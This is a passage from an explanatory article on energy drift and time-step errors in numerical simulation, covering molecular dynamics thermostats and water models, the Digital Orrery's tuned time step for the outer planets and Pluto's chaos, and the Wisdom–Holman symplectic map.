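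Even so, Kim, Fábián and Hummer (2023), in *Neighbor List Artifacts in Molecular Dynamics Simulations*, found that the default settings could ruin simulations of large membranes. The neighbor list's range was too short and the program rebuilt the list too rarely, so it missed some forces. This made the computed pressure differ slightly between directions, an error that a tolerance for energy drift does not limit. The barostat, a rule that resizes the simulated box to hold the pressure steady, responded by deforming the box until the membrane crumpled.

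### Drift as a random walk

Cottrell and Tupper (2006), in *Energy Drift in Molecular Dynamics Simulations*, worked out how a potential that is not smooth leads to energy drift. In their model, particles move along a line and interact only when two of them overlap, when a spring-like force pushes the two apart. The force starts from zero, so it is continuous, but its slope jumps at contact.

Verlet's method conserves one shadow energy exactly before contact and a different one during contact, and contact usually begins partway through a step. Let h be the length of a step, μ the fraction of the step completed when contact begins, and ω the angular frequency of the spring. Their formula implies that starting contact multiplies the energy of the pair's relative motion by 1 − μ(1 − μ)·h²ω², and ending contact divides it by the same expression with a new value of μ. The pair gains energy if contact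 starts near the beginning or end of a step and ends near the middle of one, and loses energy in the opposite case. With about seven steps per collision, as in most of their tests, one collision can change this energy by about 4%.

Because μ is effectively random, so are the gains and losses. Over many collisions, the total energy follows

E(t) = E(0)·exp[a·t + b·B(t)],

where B(t) is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. The trend a is upwards and shrinks as h⁴, while the random part b shrinks as h². At a fixed density and temperature, a does not depend on the number of particles N, but b falls as 1/√N, so in a large system the steady rise stands out from the noise. Cottrell and Tupper ran 500 simulations for each choice of parameters, and the formula fitted well except at the longest time steps. They had made the test deliberately severe, with a drift of about 5%.

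Real atoms repel one another more smoothly, so the energy in simulations of them drifts much less, and perhaps in a different pattern. Cottrell and Tupper point to earlier measurements in which a few violent collisions caused most of the drift in the shadow energy. If that is typical, the energy may stay level for a long time and then jump, so a short test run without drift is weak evidence that a long run won't drift.

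### Multiple time steps

The forces in a protein change at very different rates. A chemical bond can vibrate with a period of about 10 femtoseconds (10⁻¹⁴ seconds). The forces between distant charges change much more slowly, but calculating them takes most of the computing time because there are so many distant pairs. Multiple-time-step methods save time by computing the slow forces less often.

Mark Tuckerman, Bruce Berne and Glenn Martyna published an influential version in 1992. The program applies half a kick from the slow forces, takes n ordinary Verlet steps using only the fast forces, and then applies the other half of the slow kick. Each slow kick is n times as strong as usual, to make up for the steps without one. The whole procedure is a sequence of kicks and drifts, so it is symplectic.

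It can be unstable all the same. Suppose a mass is on a stiff spring with angular frequency ω, and the slow force comes from a weak second spring that would give a frequency Ω on its own. Let τ be the time between slow kicks. Even if the program follows the stiff spring exactly, the motion stays bounded only when

|cos ωτ − (τΩ²/2ω)·sin ωτ| < 1.

This condition fails just below ωτ = π, where the slow kicks come about twice per vibration. After half a vibration, the position and velocity have both changed sign, so a kick that sped the mass up last time speeds it up again. If the second spring is a hundredth as stiff as the first, the unstable range is about 1% wide, but inside it the energy can grow by about 3% with every slow kick. For a bond with a period of 10 femtoseconds, this resonance comes at τ = 5 femtoseconds. A protein has many other vibrations, each with its own resonances, so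 longer intervals are likely to fall in one of their unstable ranges.

Grubmüller and Tavan (1998), in *Multiple Time Step Algorithms for Molecular Dynamics Simulations of Proteins*, examined how much such errors matter for a simplified protein, a chain of 100 charged beads. They ran 232 simulations of one nanosecond each to compare six multiple-time-step methods and a plain cutoff at 10 ångströms (1 ångström is 10⁻¹⁰ metres). The six methods sorted pairs of beads into four classes by distance and computed their forces every one, two, four or eight steps. Reference runs used Verlet's method and computed every force at every step.

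The cutoff conserved energy well, but the multiple-time-step methods drifted 1,000 to 100,000 times as much as the reference. Without a thermostat to remove the heat, the protein would have lost its structure within the nanosecond. The cutoff did worse on the protein's slow movements, suppressing them by up to 40%, while none of the six other methods noticeably changed them. One of the six, a close relative of the 1992 method, made the atoms vibrate at the frequencies of its kicks and weakened the correlations between their movements. Another, which is not symplectic, showed no detectable error in any of the protein measurements. It extrapolates each slow force from the last two values computed, so its kicks depend on past positions as well as present ones.

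There are reasons to be cautious about the winning method. Grubmüller and Tavan designed it themselves and tested it on a model protein with no water around it. They also analysed only runs in which the protein kept its original shape, which would have excluded any case where a method's errors changed the structure. The cutoff result is harder to dismiss, because a 40% loss of slow motion is a large error and checking energy conservation would not have revealed it.

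### Thermostats and the flying ice cube

In an NVE simulation, which has no thermostat, heating on this scale would be obvious. With a thermostat, the temperature stays near its target, so the drift shows up only in the heat that the thermostat removes. Grubmüller and Tavan measured the drift by recording this heat.

Thermostats can also cause errors. The simplest ones multiply all velocities by a common factor to bring the temperature to its target. The popular Berendsen thermostat does the same, but gradually. *The good, the bad and the user in soft matter simulations* (2016) describes an artifact that Harvey and colleagues found with such methods. Energy drains from fast internal vibrations into slow motions, including the movement and rotation of the system as a whole. Eventually the molecules become rigid and glide through space together like a "flying ice cube", although the measured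 temperature is still correct. This violates equipartition, the rule that at thermal equilibrium every kind of motion has an equal share of the kinetic energy.

A single vibrating molecule that is also moving through space shows how this can happen. The kinetic energy of its vibration rises and falls, while that of its overall movement stays constant. The thermostat slows everything down when the total kinetic energy is above the target and speeds everything up when it is below. The vibration has more kinetic energy when it is being slowed down than when it is being sped up, so it loses more than it gains back. The overall movement doesn't have this disadvantage. As the vibration weakens, the thermostat makes up the missing kinetic energy partly by speeding up the overall movement.

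Braun, Moosavi and Smit (2018), in *Anomalous effects of velocity rescaling algorithms*, measured how kinetic energy was divided among the motions of two-atom molecules under different thermostats. They traced the artifact to a violation of balance, the requirement that a thermostat preserve the correct distribution of energies once a system has it. The 2016 review had attributed the artifact to velocity rescaling in general, including the Nosé–Hoover thermostat, but Braun et al. attributed it to simple rescaling and the Berendsen thermostat. They also showed that the main result of a highly cited study was entirely an artifact of the Berendsen thermostat.

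One of Harvey and colleagues' remedies was to draw new random velocities instead of rescaling the old ones. GROMACS normally resets the velocity of the system's centre of mass to zero at every step. This reset stops the ice cube from flying but would not correct an imbalance among the molecules' other motions.

### Is 2 femtoseconds too long for water?

Simulations of proteins usually treat each water molecule as a rigid body and use a time step of 2 femtoseconds. Rahman and Frank Stillinger, who first simulated liquid water this way in 1971, used only about 0.4 femtoseconds because water molecules rotate quickly. In 1977, Ryckaert, Ciccotti and Berendsen introduced an efficient way to keep bonds rigid, which would allow longer steps. They assumed that bond vibrations have little effect on a molecule's other motions.

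Asthagiri and Beck (2023), in *Equilibration between Translational and Rotational Modes in Molecular Dynamics Simulations*, tested the longer time steps on 2,006 water molecules, using velocity Verlet and a thermostat set to 298.15 kelvin. They calculated one temperature from the molecules' movement through space and another from their rotation. The two should be equal at equilibrium.

| Time step (femtoseconds) | Temperature from movement (kelvin) | Temperature from rotation (kelvin) |
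|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 297.9 | 298.0 |
| 1.0 | 298.3 | 297.9 |
| 2.0 | 299.2 | 297.1 |
| 3.0 | 300.6 | 295.3 |

The gap also appeared in NVE simulations, so the thermostat was not the cause.

The 2-kelvin difference comes with changes in the liquid. Asthagiri, Valiya Parambathu and Beck (2024), in *Consequences of the failure of equipartition for the p-V behavior of liquid water*, found that at constant pressure, water takes up about 0.07% more space with a 2-femtosecond step than with a 0.5-femtosecond step. For 10,000 molecules, this comes to 200 cubic ångströms, more than the 116 by which the volume of one well-studied protein changes when it folds. For a small protein called BBA, the longer step changed the computed energy of interaction with water by more than the protein's folding free energy, about 0.7 kilocalories per mole. *Equipartition and the temperature of maximum density of TIP4/2005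 water* (2025) reports that longer steps also lower the temperature at which simulated water is densest.

Chemists mostly care about differences between two states, such as a folded and an unfolded protein, and an error that affects both states equally cancels out of the difference. Asthagiri (2026), in *Large integration time-step in molecular dynamics simulation*, found that the error did not cancel for two methane molecules in water, which tend to stick together because water squeezes them out. Compared with a step of 0.5 femtoseconds, a step of 2 femtoseconds increased the predicted association by about 10%, and 4 femtoseconds by about 28%. Asthagiri had reduced the methane's attraction to a third of its usual strength to isolate the effect, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary methane.

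Part of the temperature gap may come from the way programs calculate temperature. *Faster Sampling in Molecular Dynamics Simulations with TIP3P-F Water* (2024) includes a similar test with leapfrog in place of velocity Verlet, and there longer steps made rotation hotter and movement colder. The positions are the same in both forms, but the velocities that give the temperature are not. Velocity Verlet gives a kinetic energy at the same instant as each position, while a leapfrog program can average the values from the mid-steps before and after it. Toxvaerd (2026), in *How to calculate temperature and energy in Molecular Dynamics*, proves an exact relation between the two results. For a particle of mass m under a force F,

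(velocity Verlet's kinetic energy) = (average of the two mid-step values) − h²F²/8m.

Velocity Verlet therefore always gives the lower temperature, usually by a few per cent or less. The difference is largest for light atoms under strong forces, such as the hydrogens in a rotating water molecule.

Toxvaerd regards the mid-step average as the correct value. Silveira and Abreu (2019), in *Refinement of thermostated molecular dynamics using backward error analysis*, argue instead that equipartition applies to a quantity derived from the shadow Hamiltonian. For an oscillator of angular frequency ω, that quantity lies between velocity Verlet's value, which is too low by a fraction of about (hω)²/6, and the mid-step average, which is too high by about (hω)²/12. This could explain why fast rotation looks too cold with the first and too hot with the second.

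Even if the gap is partly a measurement error, it can affect the liquid, because the thermostat relies on the same measurement. A thermostat that reads the temperature too low will heat the water above the target temperature. Hotter water pushes harder on its surroundings and makes methane molecules stick together more, which is what Asthagiri and colleagues observed. *Local Temperature Measurement in Molecular Dynamics Simulations with Rigid Constraints* reports a related imbalance between rigidly bonded carbon and hydrogen atoms at 2 femtoseconds, and interprets it as a sign that the atoms are arranged as they would be at a higher temperature.

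Asthagiri and colleagues acknowledge the velocity problem but think the main trouble is that a long step cannot follow the rotation accurately. Since they relied almost entirely on velocity Verlet, their results do not clearly separate the two explanations. Comparing the volume of water under thermostats that use each measure of temperature would help. If most of the error comes from how temperature is measured, a better formula would fix much of it without extra computation, whereas shortening the step from 2 femtoseconds to 0.5 quadruples the computation.

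Some researchers avoid very short steps by shifting mass from each water molecule's oxygen to its hydrogens, which slows the molecule's rotation. The 2024 study of TIP3P-F water found that the time step then had almost no effect on the two temperatures, but Asthagiri and colleagues found that the volume was still wrong at 4 femtoseconds, the step that people typically use with this technique. They considered the technique defensible for steps up to 2 femtoseconds.

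Velocity Verlet is stable at all these step sizes, so checking that the energy stays bounded would not reveal the problem. Asthagiri and colleagues recommend simulating a system with several different time step sizes before a large project and comparing averages such as its energy and volume.

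## The Digital Orrery: orbital drift reduced by tuning the time step

In the late 1980s, Gerald Sussman and Jack Wisdom at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also ran one simulation with many different time steps, but they did so to find a step at which their integrator's energy would barely drift. They were simulating the outer planets with a non-symplectic method, and they wanted to cover so many years that even a very slow drift would matter.

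### Why astronomers wanted such long runs

Nobody had proved that the solar system is stable. Its age suggests that it is, and the mathematician Vladimir Arnold had shown that many planetary systems are stable if the planets' masses, eccentricities and inclinations are small enough. The real planets do not meet Arnold's conditions, so astronomers turned to simulation.

Pluto was the most doubtful case, because part of its orbit lies inside Neptune's. In 1965, Cohen and Hubbard simulated 120,000 years and found that Pluto makes two orbits for every three of Neptune's. This resonance keeps the two apart, because Neptune is far away whenever Pluto crosses its path. But 120,000 years is fewer than 500 of Pluto's orbits. To learn whether the resonance could last for the age of the solar system, astronomers needed runs thousands of times longer.

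Simulating the outer planets for 845 million years would have taken nearly two and a half years on a VAX-11/780, a common minicomputer of the time, which took about an hour to simulate 40,000 years. In *A Digital Orrery*, Applegate, Douglas and colleagues (1985) describe a machine they built for such problems and named after the clockwork models of the solar system. It had ten small computers connected in a ring, one for each body. All ten carried out the same instruction at once, passing each body's mass and position around the ring until every pair of bodies had interacted. The machine took up about a cubic foot, used 150 watts and was as fast as about 60 VAXes.

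Applegate and colleagues describe the Digital Orrery's main flaw, round-off error, in a section headed "What we did wrong". The integrator loses digits in the same way as the two-step form of Verlet's method, and the machine's arithmetic chips worked to only 55 binary digits. They had to program the critical additions in higher precision, which took about 20% of the running time.

### A twelfth-order relative of Verlet's method

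The Orrery used a formula from the same Störmer family as Verlet's method. Skordos (1988), in *Multistep Methods for Integrating the Solar System*, a thesis that Sussman supervised, writes it in the form

qₙ₊₁ − 2qₙ + qₙ₋₁ = h²·(b₀aₙ + b₁aₙ₋₁ + … + b₁₂aₙ₋₁₂),

where the b's are fixed coefficients. Where Verlet's method uses only the latest acceleration, this formula adds twelve earlier ones, but it still needs only one new force calculation per step. Astronomers call the formula a 12th-order Störmer predictor. It is a predictor because it extrapolates and never corrects the result.

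The extra accelerations greatly improve accuracy. Suppose a program used Verlet's method with 32.7-day steps to follow Jupiter on a circular orbit, starting from the correct position and velocity. The energy would not drift, but each orbit would take too long by a fraction h²n²/3, where h is the time step and n is Jupiter's angular speed. After 100 million years, Jupiter would be more than 6,000 orbits behind. With the same step, the 12th-order predictor misplaces Jupiter by a small fraction of a degree.

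The predictor needs far more steps per oscillation than Verlet's method to remain stable, about 69 on the unit oscillator compared with a little over three. On Jupiter's orbit, it becomes unstable when the step exceeds about 57 days, according to Quinlan's *Resonances and instabilities in symmetric multistep methods* (1999). Raising the order lowers this limit; Skordos found that adding one more acceleration reduced it to about 40 days.

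The other drawback is energy drift. The 12th-order formula uses past accelerations but no future ones, so it lacks the time symmetry of Verlet's method. As Quinlan explains, a Störmer method that uses more than two steps cannot keep a circular orbit circular. The planet slowly spirals inwards or outwards, however short the step, and its energy drifts in proportion to time.

### The 32.7-day step

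Applegate, Douglas and colleagues (1986) first used the Orrery to simulate the outer planets for 100 million years into the future and 100 million into the past, with a step of about 40 days. The relative energy error, which is the change in energy divided by the initial energy, grew by 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ a year. By the end of each run, this small drift had put Jupiter about 50 degrees from its correct longitude, or position around its orbit, and a longer run would have increased the error.

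The numerical analyst William Kahan suggested that a well-chosen time step might remove the drift. Sussman and Wisdom (1988), in *Numerical Evidence that the Motion of Pluto is Chaotic*, report that the energy rose steadily at some step sizes and fell steadily at others, so there had to be steps in between where it did neither. To find one, they made a dozen runs of 3 million years each and many shorter ones. Longer runs let them locate these special steps more precisely, and they settled on a step of 32.7 days.

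With the 32.7-day step, the energy error over 845 million years grew by only 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁹ a year, about 600 times more slowly than with the 40-day step. Shortening the step should have reduced truncation error only about tenfold, and the rest of the improvement came from cancellation.

Earlier simulations of the outer planets had all drifted at about the same rate as the first Orrery runs. Cohen, Hubbard and Oesterwinter covered a million years in 1973, and Kinoshita and Nakai covered about five million in 1984. LONGSTOP, which ran on a Cray-1S supercomputer, covered 100 million. *Project LONGSTOP* describes modifications to the purely Newtonian model and special care over the starting conditions. Both make a simulation more realistic, but they do not reduce numerical drift.

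| Simulation of the outer planets | Years covered | Growth of relative energy error per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen, Hubbard and Oesterwinter | 1 million | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Kinoshita and Nakai | about 5 million | about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Digital Orrery, step near 40 days | 200 million | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| LONGSTOP | 100 million | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Digital Orrery, 32.7-day step | 845 million | 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

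The timeline *History of Planetary N-body Simulations* lists a 40-day step for Kinoshita and Nakai's run, the first Orrery runs and LONGSTOP. Using the same step may be why their drifts are so similar.

Sussman and Wisdom found the special step by trial. They say only that the drift depends on the step in a complicated way when truncation error and round-off error are of similar size. Milani and Nobili (1985), in *Errors in Numerical Integrations and Chaotic Motions*, point out that many computers of the time dropped the surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest number. The resulting errors have a non-zero average, so instead of averaging out like random noise, they can produce a steady drift of their own. This drift could add to the drift from truncation error or oppose it.

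Skordos saw a similar cancellation when simulating only Jupiter and the Sun with a 32-day step. The energy first fell and then rose, so Jupiter ran ahead of its true position and later dropped back towards it. The effect disappeared when Skordos did some of the arithmetic in higher precision, so round-off error must have contributed. It is unclear whether the same mechanism explains the 32.7-day step.

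### From energy drift to position error

A steady energy drift makes the position error grow with the square of time, as it does with explicit Euler on the Kepler orbit. For Jupiter, we can calculate this error from the relation between orbital energy and the mean motion n, the planet's average angular speed. The magnitude of the energy is inversely proportional to the orbit's semi-major axis, and by Kepler's third law n is proportional to the semi-major axis to the power −3/2. The mean motion is therefore proportional to the energy's magnitude to the power 3/2, so a small fractional error δ in that magnitude causes a fractional error of about (3/2)δ in the mean motion.

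Suppose δ grows steadily at a rate r, so that δ = r·t. The angular speed is then wrong by (3/2)·n·r·t at time t, and adding this up from the start of the run gives

longitude error = (3/4)·n·r·t² = (3/4)·n·t·δ.

The longitude error is thus 3/4 times the mean motion, times the elapsed time, times the relative energy error at that time. Sussman and Wisdom give the relation as a proportionality, without the factor of 3/4, and assume nearly all the energy error is in Jupiter's orbit.

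Jupiter orbits the Sun every 11.86 years, so n is 0.53 radians a year. After 100 million years at 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁹ a year, δ is 3.0 × 10⁻¹¹ and the formula gives 0.0012 radians, or 4.1 arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). Sussman and Wisdom report about 4 arcminutes. After 845 million years, the formula gives 4.9 degrees, and they report about 5. For the first Orrery runs, the formula gives 41 degrees after 100 million years, less than the reported 50.

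These are rough estimates. Jupiter has only about 84% of the outer planets' orbital energy, so if all the error is in its orbit, each result should be about a fifth larger. That brings the third figure close to 50 degrees but raises the other two to about 5 arcminutes and 6 degrees.

Tuning also has a limit, because the error in a planet's position still grows with the square of time. With the 40-day step, Jupiter's position would have been wrong by about ten orbits after 845 million years. The 32.7-day step reduced that error to 5 degrees, but after 5 billion years it would still reach about 175 degrees, almost the opposite side of the Sun.

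### Running the planets forwards and back

Sussman and Wisdom had chosen the time step because it gave a small energy error, so the small error in the final run was weak evidence that the orbits were accurate. Errors in different planets' energies might have cancelled in the total, so Sussman and Wisdom needed a check that they had not used to choose the step.

They ran the planets forwards for 3 million years and then backwards for 3 million. Newton's laws work equally well in both directions, so a perfect calculation would return every planet to its starting point. With the 32.7-day step, each planet missed by about 10⁻⁵ astronomical units, or 1,500 kilometres. (One astronomical unit is the Earth's average distance from the Sun.)

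The result agrees with the measured energy drift. Running a predictor backwards is the same as reversing all the velocities and running it forwards, so the energy keeps drifting in the same direction on the return run. The formula above implies that the round-trip error is twice the one-way error. For Jupiter this comes to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ astronomical units.

The test would have been much less informative for Verlet's method. Because that method is time-symmetric, running it backward would return a planet to its starting point even if the planet had fallen thousands of orbits behind.

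### Pluto's chaos

The first Orrery runs had shown variations in Pluto's orbit with periods of 34 million and 137 million years, far longer than the 3.7 million years in which the ellipse turns once around the Sun. Applegate and colleagues described the orbit as stable for the duration of the runs. They could establish only that the separation between neighbouring orbits takes at least about 6 million years to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7 (the e-folding time).

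Two copies of a planet that start very close together separate roughly in proportion to time if their motion is regular, and exponentially if it is chaotic. Sussman and Wisdom measured this separation for Pluto in two ways. They simulated several Plutos with slightly different starting positions, and they solved the linearised equations for an infinitesimal displacement from Pluto's orbit. Both methods gave an e-folding time of about 20 million years, and their results agreed closely until the simulated Plutos were about an astronomical unit apart.

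Round-off error in the integration supplied the initial displacement between the Plutos, and the planets' gravity then amplified it exponentially. At first, the distance between the Plutos grew as time to the power 3/2, as random round-off error should produce. A group of Plutos orbiting the Sun with no other planets separated in the same way. The growth became exponential only after about 30 million years, and only when the other planets were present.

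Numerical error distorted one of the measurements. In the first half of the run, Sussman and Wisdom used a standard technique to keep the separation between neighbouring Plutos small, moving them close together again every 275,000 years. This interval was much too short, so they were mostly measuring the growth of round-off error, and the divergence rate came out about four times too high. They discarded that estimate and used only the second half. The linearised equations do not have this problem.

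The frequencies in the planets' motion provided further evidence. Regular motion has only distinct frequencies, while chaotic motion usually also has a continuous background. Sussman and Wisdom found such a background for Pluto but not for Neptune, although both were in the same run and subject to the same kinds of numerical error.

Members of the LONGSTOP project later suggested that the chaos in Pluto's motion might result from an outdated value for Neptune's mass. Wisdom replied in *Long Term Evolution of the Solar System* that later calculations with different masses and starting conditions gave the same time scale. In *Chaotic evolution of the solar system*, Sussman and Wisdom simulated the motion of all the planets over nearly 100 million years and again found Pluto's motion "robustly chaotic".

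Chaos of this kind makes Pluto's place along its orbit unpredictable, but it does not mean that Pluto is about to leave that orbit. The orbit's size and shape did not look irregular at any point in the 845 million years. From the round-trip tests, Sussman and Wisdom extrapolated an error of less than 10 arcminutes in Pluto's longitude for the whole run, but that estimate does not allow for exponential growth of the error. At the rates they measured, round-off error alone would make Pluto's computed position meaningless after roughly 350 million years, though the run is still good evidence about the kind of motion Pluto has.

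### Why the special step did not transfer

The dozen main tuning trials covered only 36 million simulated years, about 4% of the length of the final run, which took the Orrery around three months. Tuning the time step reduced the energy drift by a factor of 600, and the round-trip test confirmed that the positions were also more accurate.

But a step that works for one set of planets on one machine may not work for another. Milani and Nobili showed that the accumulated error depends on the integrator, the step, the planet's period and eccentricity, and the computer's arithmetic. For a 12th-order Störmer predictor with a 40-day step, they calculated that raising the eccentricity of Jupiter's orbit from 0 to 0.05, about its real value, makes the error 130 times larger. Cohen, Hubbard and Oesterwinter had earlier run a test at that eccentricity and found an error within about 20% of this prediction.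 Skordos saw the cancellation in the two-body simulations only for certain ranges of eccentricity, and only with 12th-order predictors in ordinary double precision.

Sussman and Wisdom would therefore have had to repeat the search after any substantial change to the model or the computer. Adding Mercury, which orbits the Sun in 88 days, would have required a step of about two-thirds of a day just to keep the same number of steps per orbit for the fastest planet. Some later Störmer codes avoid the search by making truncation error smaller than round-off error. The symplectic Wisdom–Holman map doesn't need a special step either. In 1991 it reproduced the Orrery's results for Pluto with an untuned step of about a year.

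## The Wisdom–Holman map and its adoption in planetary dynamics

A planet subject only to the Sun's gravity follows an ellipse, and Kepler's laws give its position at any time. The other planets disturb this path only slightly, since even Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass. Verlet's method and the Digital Orrery's predictor treat the Sun's pull like any other force, so they need many short steps just to trace the ellipse. The Wisdom–Holman map instead moves each planet along its ellipse with an exact formula and approximates only the planets' pull on one another. Jack Wisdom had the idea while studying asteroids, several years before the Orrery's 845-million-year run.

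### A fast map for asteroids

The asteroid belt has gaps, known as Kirkwood gaps, at distances where an asteroid's orbital period would be a simple fraction of Jupiter's. In the 3/1 gap, an asteroid would circle the Sun three times for each orbit of Jupiter. Around 1980 the gaps still had no adequate explanation. Simulating asteroid orbits directly for more than a few thousand years took too much computation, so researchers mostly used averaged equations. These leave out the part of Jupiter's pull that changes direction about once per orbit and keep the part that builds up over many orbits because of the resonance. Even these simulations covered no more than 200,000 years.

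Wisdom (1982), in *The Origin of the Kirkwood Gaps*, extended the averaging argument by reasoning that if the fast-changing terms can be removed without altering the long-term motion, "they can also be modified." Wisdom replaced the real fast terms with artificial ones, chosen to turn Jupiter's resonant pull into a series of instantaneous kicks. The equations can be solved exactly between kicks and across each kick, so the computer evaluates only a few formulas per cycle. Wisdom put the speedup at about a thousandfold. One test orbit of 240,000 years took 40 minutes with the averaged equations and a couple of seconds with the map, although the two calculations ran on different IBM computers.

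With the averaged equations, that test orbit stayed regular throughout, but with the map its eccentricity suddenly rose after nearly 240,000 years. Wisdom found that an asteroid's eccentricity could stay below 0.05 for a million years and then jump above 0.3. That is enough for the asteroid to cross the orbit of Mars, where a close encounter might remove it. Wisdom then followed 300 test asteroids for two million years. Removing those that became Mars crossers left a gap in the right place, but narrower than the real one. *Mappings in Astrodynamics* credits Wisdom with showing in 1983 that the real gap is as wide as the chaotic region around the resonance.

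Wisdom quotes Vladimir Arnold's description of the averaging principle as "a vaguely formulated and strictly speaking untrue assertion", and the 1982 tests showed one of its limits. When Wisdom repeated the test orbit in quadruple precision, the jump came at exactly the same time, which ruled out round-off error. But the jump came later with more frequent kicks. The artificial terms therefore affected how soon an asteroid became a Mars crosser, though they did not seem to change the motion in other ways.

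### Splitting off the ellipses

The 1982 map works only near one resonance, so each new resonance requires another long derivation. It also relies on a series in the eccentricity and inclination that fails for very elongated or tilted orbits. Wisdom (2018), in *The dynamical systems approach to numerical integration*, recalls soon realising that the averaging step was unnecessary, because the artificial terms could be added directly to the full equations. Wisdom and Holman (1991), in *Symplectic maps for the n-body problem*, used this idea to build a map for any system in which one body is much heavier than the rest.

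They split the Hamiltonian into two parts,

H = H_Kepler + H_int,

where H_Kepler describes each planet moving around the Sun alone, and H_int contains the much weaker interaction between the planets. They then multiply H_int by

1 + 2cos(Ωt) + 2cos(2Ωt) + 2cos(3Ωt) + …, with Ω = 2π/h,

where h is the time step. The 1 stands for the real interaction, and the cosines are the artificial fast terms, each of which averages to zero. At t = 0, h, 2h and so on, all the cosines peak together. At every other time, the whole sum cancels. The interaction is therefore switched off except for one instant per step, when it acts as a kick h times as strong. Averaged over a step, the planets attract one another exactly as much as before.

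For this to work, the coordinates have to separate the two parts cleanly. If we measure every planet's position from the Sun, the kinetic energy contains products of different planets' momenta, because the Sun itself moves in response to each planet. Jacobi coordinates avoid this. They measure the first planet's position from the Sun, the second planet's from the centre of mass of the Sun and the first planet, and so on outwards. For two planets of masses m₁ and m₂ around a Sun of mass M, this gives

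H_Kepler = p₁²/2μ₁ − GMm₁/r₁ + p₂²/2μ₂ − GMm₂/r₂

H_int = GMm₂·(1/r₂ − 1/d₂) − Gm₁m₂/d₁₂.

Here G is the gravitational constant, r₁ and r₂ are the Jacobi distances, p₁ and p₂ are the matching momenta, and μ₁ and μ₂ are slightly adjusted planet masses. d₂ is the second planet's true distance from the Sun, and d₁₂ is the distance between the planets. The first term of H_int includes the Sun's mass but is still small, because r₂ and d₂ differ by at most about m₁/M times the first planet's distance from the Sun. H_int depends only on positions, so it changes only the momenta, like a kick in Verlet's method.

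The ellipses posed another difficulty. Astronomers usually describe Kepler motion with orbital elements such as the ellipse's size, eccentricity and tilt, whereas the kicks are simple only in ordinary x, y and z coordinates. Converting back and forth at every step would be slow. Wisdom and Holman used a method that goes back to Carl Friedrich Gauss. A planet attracted only by the Sun stays in the plane that contains its current position q and velocity v, so its position and velocity a time h later must be combinations of these two:

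q′ = f·q + g·v

v′ = ḟ·q + ġ·v,

where the dots stand for rates of change. For an elliptical orbit,

f = 1 − (a/r)·(1 − cos θ)

g = h − (θ − sin θ)/n,

where a is half the length of the ellipse's long axis, r is the current distance from the Sun, n is the planet's average angular speed, and θ is the change in an angle that marks the planet's place on the ellipse. The program finds θ from Kepler's equation by successive approximation, which usually takes only a few rounds.

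One full step of the map is then:

1. Move every planet along its own ellipse for half a step, h/2.
2. Change each planet's momentum by h times the interaction force at the new positions.
3. Move every planet along its new ellipse for another h/2.

The map has the same pattern as the form of Verlet's method that starts and ends with half a drift, except that the planets drift along ellipses instead of straight lines. As in Verlet's method, the half-step that ends one step merges with the half-step that starts the next, so the program alternates full kicks with full Kepler steps. The half-steps make the map second-order. A full Kepler step followed by a kick would give the shadow Hamiltonian an error proportional to h. With half-steps, the map is the same forwards and backwards in time, which removes that error and leaves one proportional to h².

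### Why the steps can be long

If the planets had no mass, there would be no kicks, and the map would give exact orbits with a step of any length. Every term in its error must therefore contain the interaction at least once. If ε is the typical ratio of a planet's mass to the Sun's, the map's shadow Hamiltonian has the form

H + h²·(ε·X + ε²·Y) + terms in h⁴ and higher,

where X and Y depend on the planets' positions and momenta. The corresponding terms for Verlet's method have no factor of ε, because that method approximates the Sun's gravity as well.

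For Jupiter, ε is 1/1047. If only the h² term mattered, the map could match the accuracy of Verlet's method with a step about 32 times as long, since 32² is roughly 1,000. The saving in computing time is smaller because solving Kepler's equation takes longer than moving a planet in a straight line. The step length is also limited, because the higher-order terms become important unless the kicks sample the interaction several times per orbit.

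With a step of one year, the map takes about 12 steps for each orbit of Jupiter. By the same estimate as for the 32.7-day step, Verlet's method would then make Jupiter's orbital period roughly 9% too long, even with no other planets. The map would give a lone Jupiter the right period, apart from round-off error.

### First tests

Wisdom and Holman first compared the map with conventional integrators on simplified three-body problems. They then simulated the outer planets for a billion years with a step of about one year. Wisdom reports that this took less than two weeks on an ordinary Hewlett-Packard workstation, whereas the Orrery had needed about three months for 845 million years. The computers were different, so the times alone don't show how much of the gain came from the map. But both methods calculated the forces once per step, and the Orrery's run had taken about 9.4 billion steps,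 compared with about a billion for the new one. This fits Wisdom's estimate that the map was typically about ten times faster than other methods.

The new run reproduced the 137-million-year variation that the Orrery had found in Pluto's orbit, as well as slower variations in its inclination. It also gave about the same rate of divergence between simulated Plutos that started close together. The step size, the computer and the integrator were all different, so a numerical error in the Orrery's run was unlikely to have caused Pluto's chaos.

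The next test was the whole solar system. In 1989, Jacques Laskar had found that its motion was chaotic, with nearby solutions diverging by a factor of e about every 5 million years. He had used averaged equations that kept more than 100,000 terms but necessarily left out the rest. Truncating the equations of a regular system can make it chaotic, so astronomers needed a direct simulation to determine whether the chaos was real. The longest one available, by Thomas Quinn, Scott Tremaine and Martin Duncan, covered 3 million years, which was shorter than Laskar's divergence time.

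Sussman and Wisdom used the map to simulate nearly 100 million years on the Supercomputer Toolkit, which succeeded the Orrery and was about 20 times faster. Eight runs took about 1,000 hours in total. They copied the physical model and starting conditions of the conventional 3-million-year simulation, including general relativity and the effect of the Moon, so that they could compare the two. Although the map's steps were about ten times as long, its eccentricities differed from the conventional ones by at most 0.00016 over the 3 million years. That maximum was for Saturn, and Mercury's eccentricity differed by at most 0.00002. Laskar's eccentricities had differed from the conventional ones by 0.002 to 0.008, depending on the planet, though part of that may reflect differences in the physical model.

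The 100-million-year runs confirmed that the solar system is chaotic, with a divergence time of about 4 million years, though the evidence was less clear than it had been for Pluto. When Sussman and Wisdom measured the separation between two simulated solar systems using all the planets' coordinates at once, regular motion dominated until near the end of the run. Exponential growth was clearer for individual planets, and also when they compared only the shapes and orientations of the orbits, ignoring where the planets were along them. By this last measure, the divergence time was about 20 million years at first and about 5 million later, which suggested that more than one mechanism was involved.

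### Correcting a constant error

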